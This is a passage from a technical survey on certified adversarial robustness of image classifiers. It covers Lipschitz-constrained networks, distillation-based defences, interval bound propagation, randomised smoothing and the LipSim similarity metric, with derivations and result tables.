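Huster and colleagues attributed the underfitting to the product bound. They took the total change in the slope of a network's output along a line and added the size of the slope at each end. For $|x|$ this sum is $2+1+1 = 4$. They proved that the sum is at most $2k$ for a ReLU network whose product bound is $k$, so $|x|$ needs a product bound of at least 2. Functions that oscillate need larger bounds.

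The proof holds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Huster and colleagues extend it to $\ell_2$ in one line by incorrectly claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. The column $(1,1)^\top$ is a counterexample, with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The later theorem of Anil and colleagues does cover $\ell_2$, and it shows that plain ReLU networks with a product bound of 1 cannot represent $|x|$ exactly.

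Neither theorem shows that such networks must misclassify anything. A ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can compute $|x|/2$, and comparing that with ½ gives the same decisions as comparing $|x|$ with 1. Only the certified radius is halved, and MaxMin removes this limit. Clean accuracy falls when the loss also requires margins that the network can reach only by misclassifying some images.

### Robust networks with large norms

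Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, questioned whether robustness requires small norms. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and computed the $\ell_\infty$ norm of every layer. The adversarially trained networks withstood $\ell_\infty$ attacks far better, but their layer norms were similar or larger.

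Reducing the norms during ordinary training had mixed effects. For a ResNet-18, the strongest penalty on $\ell_\infty$ norms lowered accuracy under an attack of 1/255 per pixel from 37.0% to 20.0%, while capping the singular values at 1.5 raised it to 43.2%. Liang and Huang also proved that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant if the classes are separated, because the network can be steep away from the data without becoming less robust.

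Rescaling leads to a similar conclusion, that one cannot judge robustness from layer norms without also knowing the margins. But a global certificate depends on the norms, so it misses robustness that comes only from the network's flatness near the data.

Liang and Huang also argued that a global constraint can hurt accuracy. Their example is fitting $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it closely. This is a problem for regression, where the values must be right, but classification depends only on the order of the scores. The function $1/(4x)$ preserves that order and is 1-Lipschitz on this interval.

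Their practical evidence was the 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues, whose accuracy fell to 8.4% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time kept about 59.5%. That attack can reach an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 radius at which Li and colleagues certified their network. The comparison shows that an $\ell_2$ certificate at a small radius gives little protection against a much larger $\ell_\infty$ attack.

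### Limits that apply to the ell-infinity norm

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger limit on what norm-bounded networks can represent. The limit applies to networks of any width or depth whose weight matrices have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 1 and whose activations act on each number separately.

One simple task is to label an input of $d$ zeros and ones as 1 if at least one entry is 1. Any two different inputs are an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can certify a radius of ½ on all of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that for this and similar logical functions there are datasets on which no such network can certify more than $1/(2d)$. The difficulty already appears in a single layer, whose absolute weights may sum to at most 1. If the layer treats all entries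 alike, each gets a weight of at most $1/d$. Changing one entry from 0 to 1 then moves the score by at most $1/d$, and a decision boundary halfway between the two scores leaves a certified radius of at most $1/(2d)$. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that is about 0.0006.

Taking the largest entry instead of a weighted sum avoids the problem, because the maximum moves by 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore built SortNet, a network that combines weighted sums with sorting. On MNIST, the two architectures had similar clean accuracy, 98.46% for SortNet and 97.0% for an earlier MaxMin network, but at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.40%, compared with 2.0% for MaxMin. MaxMin also sorts, but only in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it needs many layers to represent such functions.

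Zhang and colleagues state that these results do not apply to $\ell_2$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, MaxMin has the same expressive power as the absolute value activation, and experiments suggest that such networks may be expressive enough. In 2022 it was still unknown whether MaxMin networks with bounded spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

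## Distillation and robustness without a Lipschitz constraint, 2015 to 2026

Béthune and colleagues showed how much the loss can affect a 1-Lipschitz network's trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Distillation also changes the loss. Researchers first tried distillation as a defence on ordinary networks, with no bound on the Lipschitz constant, so those experiments separate the teacher's effect from that of a constraint.

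### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a student with the same architecture as its teacher on the teacher's softened probabilities. They used a high temperature during training and reset it to 1 afterwards. On one of their two networks, the success rate of an attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to the attack's reliance on gradients, which distillation had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$.

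Gradients can shrink that much without the network becoming any more robust. Suppose there are two classes and the training temperature is 15. Training divides every score by 15 before the softmax, so the student needs a lead of 75 between its scores to be as confident as an ordinary network with a lead of 5. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives the full lead of 75, and the probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-75}$ instead of $e^{-5}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is proportional to this probability, so it shrinks by a factor of more than $10^{30}$, which leaves a gradient-based attack with almost no signal. Dividing the scores by 15 restores the gradient without changing any predicted class.

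Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by reducing the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced a wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that a distilled network resists such attacks no better than an unprotected one.

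### Robust teachers and clean images

Papernot and colleagues used an ordinary network as the teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary teachers with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10. The students in the table are all MobileNetV2 networks, a small design for phones with about a fifth of the parameters of a ResNet-18. They were tested with a 20-step projected gradient attack that can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Because the results come from testing against an attack, they do not guarantee robustness.

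| Teacher | Student sees | Teacher clean | Teacher attacked | Student clean | Student attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Clean images | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Clean images | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | Clean images | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| TRADES WideResNet | Clean images | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
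| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Adversarial images | 94.75% | 0.0% | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Adversarial images | 76.54% | 44.46% | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| None | Adversarial images | – | – | 80.50% | 46.90% |

The ordinary teacher's student had no robustness, and neither did a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher. But the student of the robust ResNet-18, trained without adversarial images, kept 86% of its teacher's accuracy under attack, and a ResNet-18 student kept 90%. Distilling a MobileNetV2 student on clean images took about 5 hours, compared with 41 hours for adversarial training.

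The transfer depends heavily on the loss and the teacher, however. These students learned only from the teacher's outputs. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels 1% of the weight in the loss, accuracy under attack fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and at 5% it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.58%. Both WideResNet teachers were more robust than the ResNet-18 teacher but produced much less robust students. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet teacher with 28.36% accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.30%.

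One reason may be that matching a teacher on clean images constrains the student's outputs only at those images. The loss doesn't control how steeply the outputs change between them. Random flips and crops gave the student more points to match, which helped a little, raising its accuracy under attack from 32.05% to 38.21%.

In a later experiment, almost no robustness transferred at the same radius. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, distilled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher on clean images and tested the student with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The teacher kept 42.48% accuracy at 8/255 and 72.41% at 2/255, while the student kept 0.52% and 30.72%. The two studies used different architectures, temperatures and attacks. Temperature is unlikely to explain the difference, since Goldblum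 and colleagues' student reached 35.44% under attack at a temperature of 1, the value used in the later study. The earlier study's 20-step attack may have overstated its students' robustness.

### Matching the teacher on adversarial images

To make the transfer more reliable, Goldblum and colleagues changed one term of the usual distillation loss. In adversarially robust distillation, the student sees a perturbed image while the teacher sees the clean one:

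$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ S(x)\big)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\big\|\,S(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's output probabilities, softened by the temperature in the second term, and $\delta$ is the perturbation chosen by an attack on the student. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, the student reached 50.22% accuracy under attack, higher than both its teacher and the same network adversarially trained without a teacher.

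The teacher does not need to be robust for this loss to work. Melis and colleagues prove a condition that uses only the teacher's scores on clean images. Suppose the teacher classifies the clean image correctly, and each of the student's scores on the perturbed image differs from the teacher's score on the clean image by less than half the teacher's margin. The correct class has then lost less than half the margin and any rival has gained less than half, so the student's answer is still correct. In the table, the ordinary ResNet-18 has no robustness, yet its student keeps 44.61% accuracy under attack when it trains on adversarial images. That is about two points less than the same network achieves with no teacher, so the robustness must come from the adversarial images.

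Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a similar pattern with another loss. They trained the student adversarially, using as the target a weighted average of the true label and the teacher's output on the same adversarial image. They used ResNet-18 for both teacher and student and measured robustness on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255.

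| Teacher | Student clean | Student attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22% | 46.99% |
| Ordinary | 86.28% | 44.63% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.70% | 47.66% |

The ordinary teacher raised clean accuracy by two points but lowered accuracy under attack by more than two. Part of this contrast comes from the tuning, because Maroto and colleagues chose settings for clean accuracy when the teacher was ordinary and for robustness when it was not.

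### Certified robustness transfer

None of these students has a certificate. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, distilled networks for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If $p_A$ is the vote share of the correct class, $p_B$ the highest share of any other class and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

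$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 0.90 and 0.10, the radius is 0.32.

Their method gives teacher and student the same noisy image and minimises the distance between their output probabilities:

$$\big\|T(x+\eta)-S(x+\eta)\big\|_2,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

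The loss uses no true labels and requires no attack. If the teacher's probability for the correct class averages 0.90 over the noise and the student's is 0.02 lower, the student averages 0.88. With vote shares of 0.88 and 0.12, the radius would be 0.29, so a student that closely matches the teacher keeps most of the certified radius. The student still needs its own certificate, which is probabilistic because it comes from sampling the student's votes.

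The main benefit of distillation is speed. The teacher was a ResNet-110 trained with SmoothMix, a slower method that mixes images with adversarially perturbed copies. Training three newer architectures on CIFAR-10 took 96 hours with SmoothMix and under 12 hours with distillation, which was about eight times faster per network on average. These totals exclude the 19 hours spent training the teacher, which several students can share. When Vaishnavi and colleagues had to train a small teacher before distilling it into a single large student, they saved about half the training time.

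The students were slightly better than networks trained directly with SmoothMix. A RegNetX student had a certified accuracy of 59.36% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 56.36% for direct training. About a third of this gain disappeared when SmoothMix used the same learning-rate schedule and batch size as distillation. The teacher still contributes something, because training the RegNetX on noisy images with ordinary labels took about as long as distillation but gave an average certified radius of 0.487, compared with 0.564 with the teacher.

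A weak teacher limits its student's certified robustness. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher with an average certified radius of 0.653 reached 0.661, compared with 0.799 when trained directly.

### Certified students for ell-infinity perturbations

In 2026, two studies used distillation to improve deterministic certificates for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Both trained ordinary ReLU networks and left the proof to a verifier that runs after training. To make the proof feasible, they included interval bound propagation in the loss. This method replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker can reach and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. It gives a guaranteed but often loose lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes. For example, if two units both equal $x$, and $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0,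 but interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent and places the difference anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2.

Training on these bounds alone gives low clean accuracy, so recent methods combine them with adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts from one such method, CC-IBP, which applies cross-entropy to a weighted average of the leads on an adversarial image and the interval lower bounds on the leads. The weight $\alpha$ on the interval bounds is 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

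De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term that compares features, the activations just before the last layer. Let $t_i$ be feature $i$ of the teacher on the clean image, and let $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$ be the ends of the student's range for that feature, averaged with its value on the adversarial image using the same $\alpha$. The added term is proportional to

$$\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\ (\overline h_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

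It penalises whichever end of the range is further from the teacher's feature, which narrows the range and pulls all of it towards that feature. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer architecture.

Melis and colleagues also used an adversarially trained teacher with the student's architecture, but their method, AD-CERT, matches output probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\big\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{interval}}.$$

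The first term is the one from adversarially robust distillation, at a temperature of 1, and the second is cross-entropy on the interval bounds. With true labels, the first term would keep falling as the lead grew, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If they are 0.90 and 0.05 for two classes, the best lead of the first class over the second is $\log 18$, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

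The table gives CIFAR-10 results for both studies. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Study | Radius | Teacher clean | Teacher attacked | Teacher certified | Student clean | Student attacked | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| De Palma | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
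| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers' certified accuracies come from small samples, 500 images in De Palma's study and only ten in the other. At 2/255, AutoAttack fails on most of the images the teachers classify correctly, but the verifier cannot complete the proof for most of these images in the time allowed. The low certified accuracies therefore do not show that the teachers are easy to fool. The students are less accurate on clean images, especially at 8/255, where they lose roughly 20 to 23 points, but the verifier can prove nearly all of their predictions that survive the attack.

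Distillation narrows this loss only slightly. Over six runs at 2/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one percentage point but did not clearly improve certified accuracy. De Palma tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so the absolute figures may be slightly too high.

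AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's when Melis and colleagues ran both methods in their own code at 2/255. It was only half a point higher than De Palma's own CC-Dist result, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist. At 8/255, neither student matches SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz network for $\ell_\infty$ distances, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy.

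### Whether the teacher must be robust

Both studies also tried an ordinary teacher.

| Radius and study | Teacher | Student clean | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, De Palma | None | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| 2/255, De Palma | Ordinary | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| 2/255, De Palma | Adversarially trained | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| 8/255, Melis and colleagues | None (CC-IBP) | 53.80% | 34.80% |
| 8/255, Melis and colleagues | Ordinary | 53.31% | 35.37% |
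| 8/255, Melis and colleagues | Adversarially trained | 53.69% | 35.84% |

In De Palma's experiment, an ordinary teacher raised the student's clean accuracy by two points, as the robust teacher did, but lowered its certified accuracy below that of a student trained without a teacher. De Palma concludes that a robust teacher is a key requirement. Melis and colleagues found that replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy by only half a point. The cause of the disagreement is unclear, because the studies differ in the radius and in what the student matches, and each comparison appears to rest on single runs.

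These students have substantial certified accuracy even with an ordinary teacher, because their loss still includes the interval bounds. Students that trained on adversarial images with ordinary teachers also got their robustness from their own training. In all these methods, robustness came from a robust teacher or from the student's own robust training loss. De Palma hopes that robust teachers will also help 1-Lipschitz students.

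## Distilling an ordinary teacher into a 1-Lipschitz student, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the students described so far, a 1-Lipschitz student gets its guarantee from its own layers. Its teacher can therefore be an ordinary network trained only for accuracy, in the hope that the student gains some of that accuracy. Two short derivations show what such a student can and can't learn from its teacher. Experiments are scarce, and the main one, LipSim, concerns image similarity rather than MNIST or CIFAR-10 classification.

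### The procedure

1. Train the teacher in the usual way, with any architecture and no Lipschitz constraint.
2. Build the student from 1-Lipschitz layers, or add a penalty on its Lipschitz constant to the training loss.
3. Run the teacher on the training images and multiply its outputs by a constant, the scale.
4. Train the student to match the scaled outputs, which can be logits or the features of an earlier layer. The loss may also include the true labels.
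5. Compute an upper bound $L$ on the finished student's Lipschitz constant.
6. Certify each prediction with the radius $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$, where $M$ is the student's own margin.

The last two steps do not use the teacher, so the student's certificates are valid even if it has learned little from the teacher. Poor distillation reduces only the student's accuracy and margins.

If every layer of the student is exactly 1-Lipschitz, step 5 is trivial, because $L = 1$. A certificate for a student trained with a penalty needs a computed bound, such as the product bound. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise to each training image and penalises the network if its outputs for the original and noisy images are further apart than a chosen constant allows. The penalty only discourages violations, and only between these pairs, so the network is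 not guaranteed to satisfy the chosen constant.

Shang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Lipschitz Continuity Guided Knowledge Distillation*, used Lipschitz constants in a distillation loss to make small networks more accurate. The loss penalises the squared difference between the estimated norms of corresponding blocks in the teacher and student. If a teacher block has a norm of 4 and the student's has a norm of 1, the loss pushes the student's norm up. The estimates come from the features of one batch of images and can miss directions in which a block stretches more, so they are not upper bounds and the method provides no certificate.

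Another approach uses no student and lowers the Lipschitz bound of the trained network itself. *CertViT* (Gupta, 2023) starts from the weights of pretrained vision transformers and alternates between a step that lowers the bound and one that is meant to preserve the original clean accuracy. Gupta reports better certified accuracy than networks trained from scratch under a Lipschitz bound, but three years later Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Distillation avoids the difficulty of bounding attention layers, because a convolutional student can learn from a transformer.

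### How closely a student can follow its teacher

Let $T(x)$ be the teacher's logits for an image $x$, $a$ the scale, and $S(x)$ the logits of a 1-Lipschitz student. The matching error is

$$e(x) = \|S(x)-a\,T(x)\|_2.$$

For two images $x$ and $x'$, one can go from $aT(x)$ to $aT(x')$ by way of $S(x)$ and $S(x')$. The direct distance is at most the length of this detour:

$$a\,\|T(x)-T(x')\|_2 \le e(x)+\|S(x)-S(x')\|_2+e(x').$$

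The student is 1-Lipschitz, so the middle term is at most $\|x-x'\|_2$. Hence

$$e(x)+e(x') \ge a\,\|T(x)-T(x')\|_2-\|x-x'\|_2.$$

Suppose the scaled teacher outputs for two images are 20 apart and the images are 5 apart. A 1-Lipschitz student's outputs for them can be at most 5 apart, so its two errors add up to at least 15, an average of 7.5 per image. This minimum applies to every 1-Lipschitz function, so it can be lowered only by reducing the scale of the teacher outputs, not by using a larger student or training longer.

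If the teacher's scaled outputs for any two training images are no further apart than the images themselves, then some 1-Lipschitz function matches the scaled teacher exactly on the whole training set. This follows from Kirszbraun's theorem (1934), which extends Lipschitz functions from a set of points to the whole space. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular network can represent that function, or that training would find it.

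The choice of images on which the student matches the teacher also matters. In the ResNet-56 example of Brau and colleagues, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A margin changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the logits, so the logits must have moved by at least 7.2. A 1-Lipschitz student could match the teacher exactly at both points only if the teacher's logits were scaled by about 0.01 or less, which would reduce the margin of 10.2 to about 0.1. Matching on clean images alone does not require the student to reproduce such steep drops between them, but matching an ordinary teacher's outputs on adversarial images would.

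The same inequality applies to features if $T$ and $S$ denote the two networks' features. If the features differ in dimension, training needs an extra map between them. If the student's last layer is also 1-Lipschitz, an error in its features causes an error of at most the same norm in its logits.

### What a close match guarantees

A small matching error gives a lower bound on the student's certified radius. Write $M_T(x)$ for the teacher's margin before scaling, and let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ any rival. The student's lead of $y$ over $j$ differs from the scaled teacher's lead by the difference between two entries of the error vector. That difference is at most $\sqrt2$ times the vector's length, by the argument that put $\sqrt2$ into the certificate. The student's margin is therefore at least $a\,M_T(x)-\sqrt2\,e(x)$, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives

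$$r(x) \ge \frac{a\,M_T(x)}{\sqrt2}-e(x).$$

For example, a scaled teacher margin of 1.0 and an error of 0.3 guarantee the student a radius of at least $0.707-0.3$, or about 0.41. The certificate uses the student's actual margin, so the certified radius may be larger. If the teacher misclassifies the image, its margin is negative and the bound guarantees no radius.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, prove a similar bound for a student that learns from a weighted average of several teachers. In the present notation, with one teacher and $L = 1$, it is

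$$r(x) \ge \frac{a\,M_T(x)-2\Delta(x)}{2},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the largest error in any single logit. A scaled margin of 1.0 and a largest error of 0.2 guarantee a radius of 0.30. With the sharper divisor of $\sqrt2$, the same numbers give 0.42. The weakness of the bound in practice is that it requires the student's Lipschitz constant. The experiments in *MMT-ARD* use models that connect images with text, two of the four students are transformers, and the evaluation measures accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy.

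### Choosing the scale

Scaling down the teacher's logits makes them easier for the student to match, but it also shrinks the margins the student is trained to reach. Suppose a two-class teacher gives the two images that are 5 apart the logits $(7.07, -7.07)$ and $(-7.07, 7.07)$. These outputs are 20 apart, and both margins are 14.14. The table assumes that the student's total error is as small as possible and is split equally between the two images.

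| Scale $a$ | Distance between scaled outputs | Error per image | Scaled margin divided by $\sqrt2$ | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

No classifier can certify both images at a radius above 2.5, which is half the distance between them. A scale of 0.25 is just large enough to reach that limit, and a larger scale only adds error.

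A scale that is too large can also reduce clean accuracy if the error is spread unevenly across the images. Suppose three images of one class lie at almost the same point and a single image of the other class lies 5 away. At a scale of 1, minimising the sum of squared errors leaves an error of 3.75 on each of the three images and 11.25 on the single one. The single image's target is 10 from the decision boundary, so the student misclassifies it. At a scale of 0.25, the student can match all four targets exactly and classify the images correctly. A small multiplier in the cross-entropy loss has a similar effect.

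At the other extreme, dividing the teacher's outputs by its Lipschitz constant makes the scaled teacher 1-Lipschitz. A student could in principle copy the scaled teacher exactly, but the student would then have the teacher's tiny certified radii as well as its accuracy.

A real dataset needs one scale for many pairs of images. If the student had to match the teacher exactly on all of them, the worst pair would determine the scale, and two near-duplicates with different teacher outputs could push it almost to zero. It makes more sense to tolerate some error and choose the scale by the student's clean and certified accuracy on validation images. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured suggest that images of different classes are well separated in CIFAR-10, where the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away for 95% of images. If a teacher's outputs for such pairs were 20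 apart, as in the example, a scale of 0.23 would allow an exact match and a radius of about 2.3, sixteen times the usual 36/255. The training images thus pose no obstacle at the usual radius, but the student still has to generalise to new images.

It helps to subtract an image's average logit from each of its logits before scaling. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every logit uses up part of the Lipschitz constant without changing the softmax probabilities. If a teacher gives two images the logits $(12, 10)$ and $(2, 4)$, these are 11.7 apart. After centring they become $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which are only 2.8 apart, and both margins are still 2. The student can then match the teacher at a scale about four times as large. In its MNIST experiments, which train on labels, the paper removes the redundant direction by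 having the network produce nine scores, which a fixed length-preserving map turns into logits for the ten digits.

### Two temperatures instead of one

Centring matters when the loss compares logits directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of ordinary distillation compares probabilities, so it ignores a constant added to all logits. However, it divides the teacher's and student's logits by the same temperature, so at every temperature it is zero only when the two sets of logits are equal apart from a constant. A higher temperature softens the targets, but a 1-Lipschitz student still needs margins as large as the teacher's to match them.

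The remedy is to use separate temperatures, $\tau_T$ for the teacher and $\tau_S$ for the student. The divergence is then zero when

$$S(x) = \frac{\tau_S}{\tau_T}\,T(x)$$

apart from a constant, so the ratio of the temperatures is the scale $a$. A scale of 0.25 can come from temperatures of 4 and 1 or from temperatures of 1 and 0.25. The target logits are the same, but the probabilities are not. For the teacher margin of 14.14 in the example, the first pair gives the correct class a probability of 0.97. The second gives it more than 0.999999, so the target is practically the true label and the teacher adds almost no information. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed that at high temperatures distillation becomes equivalent to minimising the squared error between centred logits. The ratio of the temperatures therefore sets the size of the margins, and their overall level determines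 how much the loss cares about the teacher's view of the wrong classes.

The student's temperature has to be applied during training, because rescaling a finished network leaves its certified radii unchanged, whereas training with a different Lipschitz constant produces a different network. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) looked for the constant that gives well-calibrated probabilities on CIFAR-10, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A network trained with a constant of 1 was best calibrated when they multiplied its logits by 1.85 after training. Among networks trained with different constants, the best-calibrated one had a constant of about 32.

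Chiron and colleagues' method finds the permitted Lipschitz constant automatically. After each epoch, it computes the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides the constant by that temperature. Starting values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 led to results within 3% of one another. The constant was about 35 when they trained on 50,000 images and about 5 when they trained on 1,000, so a value from one experiment may not suit another. The same feedback could in principle set the student's temperature in distillation, but they trained on labels alone.

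### The missing experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

No published study appears to have distilled an ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier into a 1-Lipschitz student, although a limited search may have missed one. So there are no teacher and student accuracies to compare for any architecture, and no Lipschitz bounds or certified accuracies for such students. In 2026, De Palma still listed distillation onto Lipschitz networks as future work. An October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes margin losses and artificially generated training images as ways to improve 1-Lipschitz networks, but mentions distillation only in passing, to explain the role of temperature.

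We therefore don't know whether an ordinary teacher makes such a student more accurate on these datasets. We can't infer it from the $\ell_\infty$ experiments by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues, because their students had no Lipschitz constraint and the threat model was different.

A useful experiment would also need a control, the same student trained on labels alone. Results from Chiron and colleagues show that this control would need careful tuning. They trained one Lipschitz-constrained architecture on CIFAR-10 labels and varied only the permitted Lipschitz constant. The last row is for an ordinary ResNet-18, and the figures are averages over three runs.

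| Permitted constant | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |
| No constraint | 92.95% | – | 0.28% |

All the constrained networks would be 1-Lipschitz after rescaling, so their rows differ only in the effective temperature of the loss, yet clean accuracy ranges from 63% to almost 89%. Suppose a distilled student reached 78% clean and 60% certified accuracy. Compared with a control trained without a teacher and with a constant of 1, its clean accuracy would be 15 points higher and its certified accuracy would also be higher. But a control with a constant of 4 would match its clean accuracy and exceed its certified accuracy. To show that the teacher helps, an experiment has to tune the temperature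 for both the student and the control, then compare clean and certified accuracy together at the same radius.

The offset in the loss also needs tuning. When Chiron and colleagues combined their automatic search with an offset of 3, the network reached 76.93% clean and 63.06% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy was slightly higher than with any fixed constant in the table. Without the offset, clean accuracy was 86.59%, and the paper lists certified accuracy as 34.52% in one table and about 26% in another.

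### LipSim

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) distilled an ordinary teacher into a 1-Lipschitz student for perceptual similarity rather than classification. A perceptual similarity metric measures how alike two images look to people. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares the embeddings. The teacher was DreamSim, the leading metric at the time, which joins the embeddings of three vision transformers, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. DreamSim defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

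The test uses NIGHT, a dataset of image triplets. Each triplet has a reference image, two variations of it, and a label for the variation that people judged more similar to the reference. A metric's score is the share of triplets on which it matches the label, so guessing gives about 50%. DreamSim scores 96.16%, but small changes to the reference image easily fool it.

#### How the student gets its certificate

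The student has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which combine the skip connection of convex potential layers with the rescaling of almost-orthogonal layers. A final step projects the student's output onto the ball of radius 1, moving any output outside the ball to the nearest point on its surface. This brings the output to length 1 without increasing the distance between any two outputs. Dividing a shorter output by its length would also bring it to length 1, but could push outputs apart. The student therefore adds a constant vector before the projection to lengthen its outputs, and it abstains if an output is still shorter than 1, which never happened on NIGHT.

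Let $f(x)$ be the student's embedding of the reference image after the projection. Suppose people chose variation $x_0$ over variation $x_1$. All embeddings have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two of them is their dot product, and the lead of $x_0$ is

$$M = \langle f(x),\, f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rangle.$$

The attacker may change only the reference image. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves $f(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and so changes the lead by at most $\varepsilon\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2$. The certified radius is therefore

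$$r = \frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}.$$

If the lead is 0.1 and the embeddings of the two variations are 0.5 apart, the radius $r$ is 0.2. The general formula for two scores would divide the lead by 2 and give only 0.05. The radius is the distance from $f(x)$ to the plane of points equally far from the two embeddings.

#### Training in two steps

Distillation used ImageNet images without their labels. The student received each image twice, once plain and once with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour, while the teacher received only the plain version. Ghazanfari and colleagues added the colour changes to make the student rely less on colour and more on content. The loss was the root-mean-square difference between the student's and teacher's embeddings. They left out the projection at this stage.

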